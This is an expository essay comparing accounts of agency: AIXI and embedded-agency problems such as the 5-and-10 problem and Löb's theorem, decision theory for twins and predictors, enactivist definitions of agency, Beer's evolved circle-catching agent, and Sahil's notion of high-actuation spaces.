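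These results about seeking and avoiding death assume an agent that already knows its environment. AIXI has to learn about its environment, and surviving misleads it about the risk of death. Suppose it is comparing the hypothesis that every step carries a 10% chance of death with the hypothesis that the environment is safe but otherwise identical. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9, so after 22 steps the odds are about a tenth of what they were. Only dying would be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying from the actions it actually takes goes to zero, however dangerous those actions are. It can still believe that actions it never takes would kill it, because if it always keeps away from a cliff, for example, it gets no evidence about jumping.

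This reply disproves the claim that AIXI cannot represent an end to its percepts, but it does not show that AIXI would expect an anvil to cause one. Rob B argues that any program that reproduces AIXI's whole history and then stops for good will be longer than some program that reproduces the same history and continues, so AIXI will give more weight to the second. Xia replies that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 a good predictor could well expect 2 and then zeros forever. Rob B answers that a working robot's history does not look like a countdown, since every dark or unrewarding period in it has ended. His argument is informal, because program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, but Martin and colleagues' theorems about survival do not help AIXI here either.

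The mushroom is a harder case for AIXI's defenders than the anvil. The agent keeps receiving percepts after eating it, so they can't interpret missing probability as death. They can describe some kinds of damage as facts about the environment. For example, if a blow makes the left arm move whenever AIXI chooses the right, AIXI can treat this as a new rule about what its choices do. But AIXI's formula has no term for damage that changes how the agent chooses.

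### The five and the ten

An agent that can reason about itself has a problem even when nothing threatens it. Suppose it is choosing between the $5 bill and the $10 bill and wants only money. If it knows its own program and everything that follows from it, it also knows which bill it will take. A Bayesian agent commonly evaluates an action A by the probability of each outcome B given A. If it is certain that it will not do A, then

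P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0/0

which has no value. The agent can't compare the two bills, because it already regards taking one of them as impossible.

Replacing probabilities with proofs leads to a stranger result. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, which Fallenstein wrote during or just after a MIRI workshop in December 2013, builds on work by Vladimir Slepnev, Yudkowsky and others. It starts from the rule that an agent takes an action only if it has found a proof that the action achieves its goal. Demski and Garrabrant use a version of the problem with two short programs that can each refer to the other's code.

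- The agent, A, searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.
- The universe, U, returns whatever A returns.

It looks as though A should find no proof in favour of the $5 and take the $10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can show that a statement P would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove P. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

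□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the statement "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, A finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5, and so does U.
2. The first half of P is then true, because both programs returned 5. The second half is true as well, because A did not return 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
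3. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning relies only on the code of the two programs, so A's own proof system can carry it out.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. A finds the proof and returns 5.

Because A does not take the $10, the statement "if A takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense, but so is "if A takes the $10, it gets a million." A's mistake is to treat such a statement as information about what the $10 is worth. Demski and Garrabrant call A's proof spurious. A cannot correct the mistake by thinking for longer, because it takes a long search to find such a proof.

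They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because A takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An agent that looked for the shortest proof about both bills and took the better one would get this case right, since it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if the universe were harder to analyse, the genuine proof would get longer, while a spurious one could stay short.

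Making the agent uncertain about its own behaviour does not reliably help. Suppose it almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The probability of going right is no longer zero, so the agent can divide by it. But the agent now associates going right with being damaged, and it may keep going left for that reason alone. Forcing it to try each action occasionally at random gives it experience of the alternatives, but that experience can also mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read their source code. If the applicant steals only as a rare random experiment, the theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have predicted it, whereas a settled policy of stealing would lose them the job.

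People take the $10 without difficulty. Someone who is sure of taking it may believe something absurd about what would happen otherwise ("I'd have to be blind!"), but this does no harm because it counts against the worse option. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option.

Löb's theorem also makes robust delegation difficult. Suppose an agent wants to trust any successor that reasons as it does, so it accepts, for every statement P, that P is true if its own system can prove P. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove every P, including contradictions.

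### Copies and predictors

The five-and-ten problem involves one agent in a very simple world. A larger world may contain other things that make the same decisions as the agent, such as a second robot with Emmy's program and memories. Two long-standing theories of rational choice disagree about what Emmy should do in that case.

Suppose the two robots play the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which they are in separate rooms and each can cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

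*Evidential decision theory* treats an action as evidence about the rest of the world and recommends the action that would be the best news. Emmy's twin runs the same program, so she can expect it to make the same choice she does. She can therefore expect 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so the theory recommends cooperating.

Under *causal decision theory*, Emmy should consider only what her action causes, and nothing she does can affect the other room. Let p be the probability that her twin cooperates. Cooperating gives her 3p on average, and defecting gives her 4p + (1 − p), which is 3p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so by this theory she should defect. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

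An agent can also face a predictor instead of a copy of itself. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. If the predictor is reliable enough, evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box.

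This disagreement does not arise for Alexei. His game depends on him only through the buttons, so his choice is evidence only about its own effects in the game. Evidential and causal decision theory also both run into difficulty when the agent is part of its environment. Evidential decision theory uses conditional probabilities, so it can run into the division by zero. Causal decision theory can avoid that by replacing whatever would have determined the action, as in Pearl's surgery on equations, but this requires specifying what to replace. Replacing the movement of one robot's arm leaves its twin as it was, while replacing the output of the program that both robots run moves both arms. For Demski and Garrabrant, whether Emmy controls both robots depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". One idea is that she has full "logical control" over exact copies and less over things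 that merely resemble her, but they do not know how to work out how much less.

They also describe a game in which the other player simply reasons well. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob does best by stating what he believes. If Alice has a low card and shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always showed low cards, Bob would know that a hidden card was high, and she would lose a dollar whenever she had a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ every time and she loses 25 cents. Under *updateless decision theory*, she does what she would have committed to before she saw the card, so she keeps a low card hidden. The theory also handles copies and predictors well, but it works only if the earlier Alice could foresee every situation she might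 face.

### A world too large to hold

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among a learner's hypotheses. To satisfy it, Emmy would need a complete model of her world. Since she is part of that world, the model would have to include her in every detail and still have room for everything else. A program can obtain a copy of its own code, as A does in the five-and-ten problem, but it can have the code without knowing everything the code will do. Emmy would need to know everything that she and the rest of the world will do.

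Even if realizability fails and every hypothesis is false, AIXI's total loss is at most ℓ bits greater than that of any ℓ-bit program, where loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. This is because AIXI's mixture assigns the data at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that the program assigns. For that reason, Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI need not assume that the world is computable, only that all the predictors it competes with are.

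Other guarantees also fail when none of the learner's hypotheses is true. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads one time in three and that it lands heads two times in three. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so if the odds start even, they equal 2 to the power of heads' lead over tails. When heads are ten ahead, the learner is more than 99.9% sure that the coin favours heads. The lead of a fair coin drifts, and sooner or later tails will be ten ahead and the learner will be equally sure of the opposite. It will keep swinging forever without settling on a reasonable opinion. Demski and Garrabrant add that the learner's probabilities may not match frequencies, its estimates of averages or hidden quantities may be badly wrong, and it may misidentify causes. The known results about how well AIXI acts,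 rather than how well it predicts, all assume realizability.

An agent also has limited computation, so it might know the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe but be unable to calculate most of what follows. The standard Bayesian framework rules this out by assuming that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Uncertainty about those consequences is called *logical uncertainty*. It makes ordinary updating hard to apply, because an agent that does not know what a hypothesis predicts cannot tell how much the evidence supports it.

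Researchers have tried to do without realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory for analysing reinforcement learning without this assumption. Reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer some questions about programs at random, make the assumption hold for agents that reason about one another, but those agents need unlimited computing power.

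### A small outsider and an unlimited insider

Unlike Alexei, Emmy is inside her world and has limited computing power. Changing one of these conditions at a time shows which one causes each failure.

Suppose Alexei still plays from outside, but the game is too big for his poor memory. He loses realizability, and his beliefs can swing as the coin-watcher's do. However, nothing in the game can hit him, and he can still compare one button with another. So the loss of realizability comes from his being too small for the game. A bigger memory could in principle fix this for an outsider, but an agent inside its world cannot become bigger than that world.

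Even with unlimited computing power, Emmy would still be inside her world, and an anvil could still destroy her. Rob B argues that AIXI fails to account for this because of its Cartesian structure, not because it is uncomputable. He points to AIXItl, the computable version, which has the same flaw. Extra computation makes the five-and-ten problem worse, because A takes the $5 only if its search is long enough.

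However, only the anvil problem counts against dualist models. AIXI errs there because it assumes a separation between agent and environment that a robot in a laboratory does not have. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent fails because its designer has given up that separation without replacing it. AIXI would take the $10 once it had learned what the bills were worth, since each of its programs specifies what would follow from either choice. Demski and Garrabrant come close to conceding this. They observe that the right answer looks obvious to readers because readers stand outside the problem and can imagine putting a different agent into it. Imagining this already requires separating the agent from the rest of the world, "which is most of the work" of solving the problem.

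Some of the details depend on the formalism. The spurious proof arises only if the agent reads a logical "if" as a statement about consequences, and the agent seeks death only if rewards are negative and death is worth exactly 0. Different designs would avoid both problems. The disagreement over the twins is more general, because it requires only that something in the world resembles the agent. A Bayesian with unlimited computing power would still face it, and no choice of reward scale would remove it.

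Demski and Garrabrant worry that dualism is an approximation, which they expect to break down more often as AI systems become smarter. They do not expect future machines to lose money over $5 bills or to run on formal logic. They compare themselves to a computer scientist who studies a model too slow to run because it explains something about programs that do run. The $5 agent gives this worry some support, since more thinking makes it perform worse, but it is a program of a few lines in a world built to expose its flaw. They say they have not tried to settle how far the same is true of systems that people actually build.

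## The case that agent and environment define each other

Demski and Garrabrant place the agent inside the world, but they still start with an agent. Emmy already has goals, options and a body, and the open problems concern how she can reason well from inside the world. A third group of theorists asks what makes one part of the world an agent at all. They hold that an agent and its environment form together, through the processes that connect them, so nobody can fully describe one without the other. Many of them belong to the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that explains thinking through the way living bodies maintain themselves in their surroundings.

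### Systems that produce themselves

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, to describe how a living cell is organised. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own parts, including the boundary between it and its surroundings, and those parts keep the network running. A cell's metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds the ingredients of metabolism close enough together to react. A car factory is not autopoietic, because other firms make its walls and machines.

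Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated the idea with a small computer model. Three kinds of particle move about on a grid. A catalyst joins pairs of substrate particles into links, the links bond into chains, and a chain can close around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the closed chain, but the catalyst and any loose links cannot. Links also decay, leaving gaps that loose links from inside drift into and close. Without the catalyst, no new links form and the chain falls apart. The boundary is therefore one of the products of the process and lasts only as long as the process does, whereas a dualist model starts with the boundary already drawn.

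Self-production (autopoiesis) on its own is all or nothing. If one cell has enough sugar for an hour and another has enough for a day, both are producing themselves now, so by this standard they are doing equally well. Yet a bacterium swims up a sucrose gradient, and Thompson (2011) explains this by saying that sucrose is food for the bacterium and more of it is better than less. Autopoiesis alone cannot account for "better", so Thompson follows Ezequiel Di Paolo, who in 2005 added a requirement he called adaptivity, the ability of a system to register whether conditions are improving or deteriorating for it and to regulate itself accordingly. An adaptive cell acts before its sugar runs out. It need not learn, since the rule by which it regulates itself could stay the same all its life.

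This seemingly small addition brings purpose into the description of a cell. *Living systems*, a comparison of the original theory with the enactive approach, notes that talk of purpose and value usually has no place in descriptions of nature, and asks whether living things are an exception. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) find the label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading because the main developments have extended Maturana and Varela's framework and perhaps departed from it.

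### Three conditions for being an agent

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turned these ideas into a test for agency. They objected that the usual definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, rely on words such as "perceive" and "act" that already assume an agent. Their own definition sets three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

*Individuality* means that the system separates itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer are a "workplace" only because someone groups them that way. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that an artefact gets its identity from people, whereas an organism's identity is its own. Barandiaran and colleagues add that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another, and so on without end. Their criterion is a network of processes in which each process depends on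 at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. Other proposals instead locate an agent's boundary statistically, such as those based on Markov blankets, the variables that screen a system's inside from its outside.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two simpler definitions of this source. If the source is whatever supplies the energy, a gliding bird hardly acts, because the wind supplies most of it. If the source is whatever best predicts what happens next, a person who dives off a cliff is hard to distinguish statistically from one who falls, because gravity dominates both descents. The diver differs by making a few muscle movements that change how body and world interact. On their account, an agent repeatedly changes how it interacts with its environment, though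 it need not do so all the time.

*Normativity* means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. For example, a cell can fail to restore its balance after a disturbance, and that failure affects whether it survives. A planet moving according to the laws of physics cannot fail in this sense.

*Defining Agency* applies the conditions to the first five cases below. It does not discuss a thermostat or a river, but its reasoning extends to them fairly easily.

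| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Own norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | In part | No |
| River | No | In part | No |

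The bacterium passes because its metabolism builds the cell, powers the flagella that move it, and depends on the food it reaches by moving. A thermostat does change how the room and the boiler interact, but a factory made it and a resident chose its 21-degree setting. It is also unharmed if the room freezes. Fitting it with a battery that fails in the cold would make its operation depend partly on heating the room, but it would still not make or repair any of its own parts.

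The river is harder to dismiss because its flow cuts the channel and the channel directs the flow, so it alters the conditions of its own later movement. But rain and gravity drive the flow, and the water would still run downhill if the channel vanished, so the parts do not depend on one another as a cell's reactions do. Drying up is also not a failure on the river's part. The hydrologist chooses whether the river includes its tributaries, its floodplain or the groundwater beneath it.

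Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. A habit might qualify if performing it keeps it going, and so might a self-sustaining pattern of brain activity. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still defends the general view and traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy.

The requirement that an agent's norm come from within conflicts directly with standard practice in reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto's rule places the calculation of reward outside the agent, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency at all. The two sides use the word "agent" for different purposes. An engineer who needs a robot to collect cans has good reason to control its reward, even if a biologist would not call the robot an agent.

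### Two systems in one another's equations

Beer (1995), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent-Environment Interaction*, gave the relational view its standard mathematics. A dynamical system is a set of quantities together with a rule for how they change over time. Let x be the state of the agent and y the state of the environment. Then

dx/dt = A(x; S(y))

dy/dt = E(y; M(x))

The left-hand sides are rates of change. A and E are the rules by which agent and environment change, and whatever follows the semicolon is a parameter, a quantity that the rule takes as given. S turns the state of the environment into a parameter of the agent, as a sensor does, and M turns the state of the agent into a parameter of the environment, as a motor does. Each system therefore changes the rule that currently governs the other. This is *coupling*, and Beer claims that the two systems are in general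 jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. He describes an agent as well fitted to its environment when the path of the coupled pair satisfies some constraint, such as an animal's energy never reaching zero.

A very simple pair shows why responsibility can be joint:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −x

Holding y at 1 makes x rise steadily for ever, and holding x at 1 makes y fall in the same way. When both are free to change and start from x = 1 and y = 0, the solution is x = cos t and y = −sin t, so both oscillate between 1 and −1 indefinitely. Neither equation oscillates alone, so a researcher who studied x only with y held fixed would never see the oscillation.

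Anyone who has both equations can solve them, so the pair is not mysterious. The equations do rule out crediting the behaviour to the agent alone, but coupling by itself does not overturn the dualist model. AIXI and its environment also affect each other at every step, and in Beer's equations S and M are fixed channels and the forms of A and E never change.

Barandiaran and colleagues start from a similar pair of equations and add a line to express asymmetry:

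Δp = H(x), during some interval T

Here p is one of the conditions that govern the coupling, and the agent's state changes it for a time. When the diver pushes off, their legs change p, and the equations for falling replace those for standing on rock. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the extra line has a weakness, because a modeller can often choose whether to write something as a parameter or as another variable. The asymmetry may therefore lie in how the modeller wrote the equations.

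### An agent that catches circles

Beer then looked for joint responsibility in a case complicated enough to count as simple cognition. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. The agent is a disc 30 units wide that moves only left and right, and its eye has seven rays spread over 30 degrees. A ray's signal is stronger when the object it hits is nearer. The objects fall at a constant speed, starting up to 50 units to either side of the agent. The circles are 30 units across and the diamonds have sides of 30 units, so a circle fits exactly inside a diamond and only the corners differ.

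Seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which connect to one another and drive two motor neurons. The agent's strategy came from an evolutionary search that varied the connection strengths and the neurons' other properties, and kept the networks whose agents ended close to circles and far from diamonds. Seven of the fourteen runs produced an agent that scored above 90%. The best agent averaged 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used in the search and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. It still catches a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because the network, the body and the scene are all symmetrical, so nothing moves it to one side.

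The agent first centres the object in its view and then scans back and forth beneath it. It makes smaller and smaller sweeps under a circle until it stops in the middle, but makes one large movement away from a diamond. Beer thinks the scanning probably enlarges the small differences between the shapes, since the agent's seven rays give almost the same picture of both early in the fall. The agent therefore helps produce the signals it uses to tell the objects apart.

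When Beer held an object still at different heights, the network's response changed with the distance. At 75 units the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond. At 50 units it did the reverse, so the network contains no fixed rule of the form "if circle, approach". In a normal trial the reversal doesn't affect the result, because by 50 units the agent has already centred itself under a circle or moved away from a diamond. Its success therefore depends on objects arriving from above at the usual speed.

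Beer also swapped the object for the other shape partway through the fall to find out when the agent became committed to catching or avoiding it. With a falling circle, the agent was uncommitted while it centred the object, largely committed to catching during the first scan, and uncommitted again during later scans. The commitment became stable only when the catch or escape was nearly complete. Beer concludes that it makes little sense to place the decision before the behaviour that expresses it.

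In one sense, though, the skill is in the network, because the same body under the same circles would fail if someone scrambled the evolved connections. Beer's analysis allows for this and includes a study of what the neurons contribute. But it also shows that a study of the network alone would miss something, because the connections produce the skill only with this body and these falling objects, just as the equation for x produces a swing only when y is free to move.

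Critics also complain that relational accounts predict little, since almost everything interacts with its surroundings and no one can work out what will happen next from the word "coupling" alone. Beer largely accepts this criticism of the general idea. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he calls the mere notion of a dynamical system "too weak to serve as a scientific theory of anything". A specific model can predict more. Beer tested his agent on shapes between a circle and a diamond, which it had never encountered during its evolution. It caught shapes up to about 30% of the way to a diamond and avoided most of the rest, but it also caught a surprising number at about 85%.

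The paths of the coupled system explain this mistake, which the evolutionary score never measured. Objects that start on the left and on the right produce two bundles of paths that wind around each other. For circles, the bundles cross three times and then merge in the middle, where the agent catches the object. As the shape becomes more like a diamond, the bundles unwind, and at about 85% they collide at what would have been their third crossing, so the agent catches something it should avoid. However, Beer had all sixteen equations of the system, and nobody has such equations for an animal. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the analysis a "tour de force" and a concrete sample of the understanding that researchers like Beer may realistically hope for.

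### Whether coupling makes one thing out of two

Two things can constantly influence each other and still be distinct. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make this point against the thesis of the extended mind, which Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Clark and Chalmers's example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes in a notebook what other people would remember, and they count the notebook as part of his mind. Adams and Aizawa reply that it is a fallacy to infer that something is part of a thinking system because it is closely connected to that system. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), they give the example of the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends with the temperature of the room and so controls the machine that changes the temperature. The strip and the room are closely coupled, but only the strip bends.

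This defeats any argument that rests on coupling alone, but not Beer's main claim, which is about behaviour. Catching a circle involves both the agent and the circle, and Beer can say so without claiming that the circle is part of the agent's nervous system.

Barandiaran and colleagues agree that coupling alone is too weak a criterion, and they require mutual dependence. Otto's notebook does not qualify, since it would last for years in a drawer without him. A beaver's dam is harder to rule out, because it decays unless the beaver repairs it and the beaver's safety depends on it. By their criterion, the upkeep of the dam looks like part of the network that makes up the beaver. They leave open how to treat tools and whether features of the environment that depend on the agent should count as part of the agent. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk applies their conditions to human-machine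 systems and groups of people, and argues that this approach can show that such systems are autonomous agents, while an approach based on intentions cannot.

In one scenario in *GG-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025), an imaginary animal called the tetrapus finds a hole with one tentacle and keeps the tentacle there while it feeds. When it smells a predator, it pulls. It needs no stored record of where the hole is, because the tentacle's position serves as a memory. Adams and Aizawa could accept this and still deny that the hole is part of the animal's mind. But even if they are right about where minds end, a scientist who looked for the memory only in the animal's brain would not find it.

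Heylighen and Beigi reject the question of where the mind stops. They call the extended mind thesis misguided because it assumes that mind begins in the brain and then reaches out, whereas they take mind to be a property of all minimally active matter. They define an agent as anything that a reaction needs but does not use up, like a catalyst in chemistry:

A + X → A + Y

Heylighen and Beigi define an agent A as something that turns condition X into condition Y, so even a thermostat counts. The definition avoids the fallacy Adams and Aizawa describe, but it includes so many things that calling something an agent tells us very little about it. It also conflicts with *Defining Agency*, in which Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to benefit or suffer from what it does, because Heylighen and Beigi's agent is unchanged by each reaction.

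### What matters to an organism

A relational account of norms leads to the claim that organisms determine what is relevant to them and algorithms do not, as Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization*. An algorithm works in what they call a small world, where someone has already fixed the options, the facts to consider and the meaning of the symbols. An organism lives in a large world, where it could attend to indefinitely many things and most problems are ill-defined, so it has to settle what the problem is before it can apply any rule. A rule for picking out relevant facts would not help, because something would first have to choose what that rule checks.

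Jaeger and colleagues think organisms escape this regress because they make themselves. A cell must keep rebuilding itself, so it has needs that make sugar matter to it even before anything represents sugar as valuable. They conclude that no algorithm can fully capture the process.

The argument does not fully support its conclusion. Plausibly, no programmer could list in advance everything that might matter to an animal, but a program could still come to use a feature nobody listed. Beer's agent tells the shapes apart mainly by their width, and avoids most objects wider than about 33 units, although nobody programmed it to measure width. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that Beer had already narrowed the agent's world by choosing the rays, the shapes and the score. But evolution did something similar for *E. coli*, whose receptors limit what it can respond to. They would say that self-maintaining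 organisms themselves carried out this evolution. That is true of bacteria and explains why sugar matters to them, but it does not show that no other process could produce a sense of what matters.

### Agency as something people attribute

Sociologists and anthropologists consider a different relation, the one between an agent and the people who treat it as one. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) object to AI researchers who write of systems with "increasing agency", as if agency were a substance that builds up inside a model. They cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who denied that agency is a measurable quantity and urged researchers to study how it varies with time and place. Samoan grammar, for example, can give clues to whether the speaker regards someone as an agent. In a 2024 study by Fabian Anicker and a colleague, some users of a chatbot came to see it as an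 agent and others did not, so the model alone cannot explain the difference.

Timaite and Castelle also point to a motive for calling models agents. If a software agent deletes a customer's files, the developer has an interest in saying that the agent did it, because this can move blame from the firm that built the model to a network that nobody can question or fine. They therefore want regulators to ask when a society should license something to count as an agent.

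This warning about blame holds whatever agency turns out to be. The claim that agency cannot increase is weaker, because some of what engineers call agency can increase. They can measure how long a program works before a person has to step in, and that time can grow even if nobody changes what they call the program. Timaite and Castelle recognise that some AI researchers already grade autonomy by how much control a person keeps, which is a relation between the person and the system. They object when the same researchers treat "full autonomy" as a property a system could come to have by itself.

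Their view also conflicts with the biological one. Bacteria swam towards food for billions of years before anyone could attribute agency to them. Barandiaran and colleagues' regress applies here too, since whoever attributes agency must already be an agent. A sociologist can answer that people attribute agency to one another and nobody has to come first, but that answer works only for a community, not for a bacterium. Studies of attribution can show when people treat something as an agent, but not that being an agent consists only of being treated as one.

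### Why Emmy is not this kind of agent

Embedded agency still treats the agent as an optimiser but places it inside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant do not require Emmy's goals to have anything to do with staying in existence. Barandiaran and colleagues do, so Emmy would not be an agent in their sense if her programmers simply gave her a function to maximise. Neither would AIXI or the can-collecting robot. Beer's circle-catcher would not qualify either, because its score came from outside, its body can't wear out and missing a circle does it no harm. Beer's experiment, the best known on coupling, is therefore not a model of full agency, although Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a model can explore one of their three conditions without meeting them all.

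The relational view deals more naturally with an anvil that would destroy the agent or a mushroom that would alter how it responds. Martin and colleagues had to treat the probability missing from AIXI's model as the probability of death, and whether the agent avoided death depended on the reward scale its designer chose. A self-maintaining system's norms come from the possibility that it will cease to exist, so there is no reward scale to set. Poison that alters how a cell responds needs no special treatment either, because it changes the same network that produces the cell's actions.

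The five-and-ten problem and the twins problem do not arise for a bacterium, because it never proves anything about its own choices. This also limits what the relational view offers Emmy. She will still exist whichever bill she takes, so a norm of self-maintenance gives her no reason to prefer ten dollars to five.

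## What changes when matter becomes cheap to shape and quick to respond

Sahil studies what happens to people's reasoning as more of the world responds to what they say and want. A bacterium, by contrast, doesn't respond to what a biologist writes about it. In *High Actuation Spaces*, Sahil predicts that physical surroundings will increasingly behave as imagination does, changing easily and almost at once. The proposal is undated, but he had written it by 1 December 2023, the application deadline for AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Nicky Pochinkov's *AISC 2024* (2023) lists it among the camp's projects. Sahil developed the proposal in conversation with Demski and others at MIRI. Demski had seen several people try to follow these ideas and give up, so he wrote his own explanation, *What, if not agency?* (September 2025). He describes it as somewhere between Sahil's thinking and his own,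 and warns that perhaps nobody endorses it.

### Imagination as a physical process

Sahil asks his readers to imagine a laptop painted like a zebra. Their neurons change their activity, and an image appears almost immediately. Imagining this is as physical as painting a real laptop, but it takes far less effort. He finds the phrase "the physical world" "subtly dualistic" because people use it for everything except their minds.

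A physicalist has to agree about the neurons, but that isn't enough to support the forecast. Someone can imagine a bridge in a second partly because the imagined bridge never has to carry a lorry. Software might make it almost as easy to produce drawings for a real bridge, but builders would still have to lift the steel. The forecast is therefore most plausible for text, images and programs, and less so for things that must bear loads or feed people.

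To actuate something is to make it move or change. High actuation is relative to an agent, since a piano responds instantly to a pianist's wishes but not to a beginner's. Sahil is uneasy about the word "space" in his title because it suggests something that exists regardless of who is acting, while "lens" would suggest something that exists only in the observer. In *What, if not agency?*, Demski gives the example of paint, which lets an artist put almost any colour anywhere, though purple was scarce for centuries because dyers had to crush huge numbers of snails to make it. Plastics are another example, because manufacturers can mould them into any shape and change their properties with additives.

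### Gestures, money and values

Sahil's most detailed example is the movement of hands. People can put their hands into endlessly many positions with almost no effort, and hands never settle into a final one. Anatomy limits the possible positions, but within those limits custom mostly determines which ones people use. A handshake may begin as something people happen to do, and then parents teach it to children as the correct way to greet someone, so a description of behaviour becomes a rule for it. Nobody could discover why a raised middle finger is insulting by studying only the finger. Sahil calls modularity, being able to understand a part separately from the rest, "a luxury of low-actuation".

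He therefore attributes three main features to high actuation: it has no final resting state, descriptions shade into prescriptions, and modularity is weak. He adds that people need some forms to stay fixed. For example, two friends can invent a private handshake only because an ordinary one already exists for them to vary.

Money can be cheap to make and still hard to change. Each person accepts banknotes because other people do. Anyone can create a new cryptocurrency in minutes, but even an exact copy of an established one would not immediately be worth as much. Once habits of acceptance are fixed, they influence how people behave. People can also forget what money was for and just try to increase their bank balance.

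Sahil's most important example is the mind, and he suggests thinking of values as its internal currencies. On this view, the line between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means blurs. For example, someone might take up running to lose weight and later run because they love it. Sahil's view conflicts with the usual account of Emmy's problem, in which she needs her future self to keep her present goals. If values are never finished, preserving them exactly might be the wrong aim.

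This also makes Sahil suspicious of a common argument about capable agents. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. If it starts with C, it will pay to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C, ending up with what it had at the start but three pennies poorer. Theorists often infer that capable agents will get rid of such preferences. Sahil replies that this argument ignores the high-actuation side of the situation. The argument does assume that the agent's preferences stay the same during the three swaps. But an agent whose values shifted might lose even more, so flexible values alone don't refute the usual conclusion. Sahil would need to say which changes in values protect an agent and which make it easier to exploit.

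### The chart slip

Sahil uses the term "chart slip" for the mistake of predicting that money will have no substrate. In geometry, a chart assigns numbers to the points of a shape, and one chart may miss a point that another covers.

Suppose a traveller starts at x = 0 on an endless line and moves one unit per hour. The ordinary chart has no number for the point at infinity. A second chart labels each point y = 1/x, so infinity is at y = 0, but the point x = 0 has no number.

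After an hour, the traveller is at x = 1, which is also y = 1. The table shows that the traveller does not reach infinity in the next hour, even though it looks only one unit away and the traveller moves at one unit per hour.

| Hours | x | y = 1/x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

The prediction took the remaining distance from the y chart and the speed from the x chart. A steady speed in x becomes slower and slower in y, so the traveller never reaches y = 0. Either chart is safe to use if the distance and speed come from the same one.

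Let x be the thickness of money's substrate, and suppose it starts at 1 and halves with each new form of money. After ten halvings, x is less than 0.001 and looks like zero on a graph. Thinness, 1/x, has meanwhile grown from 1 to 1,024. It can keep doubling forever without becoming infinite, as it would have to for money with no substrate. A prediction that money will soon do without matter, based on how little thickness remains and how fast thinness is growing, mistakenly combines two charts in the same way as the traveller's prediction.

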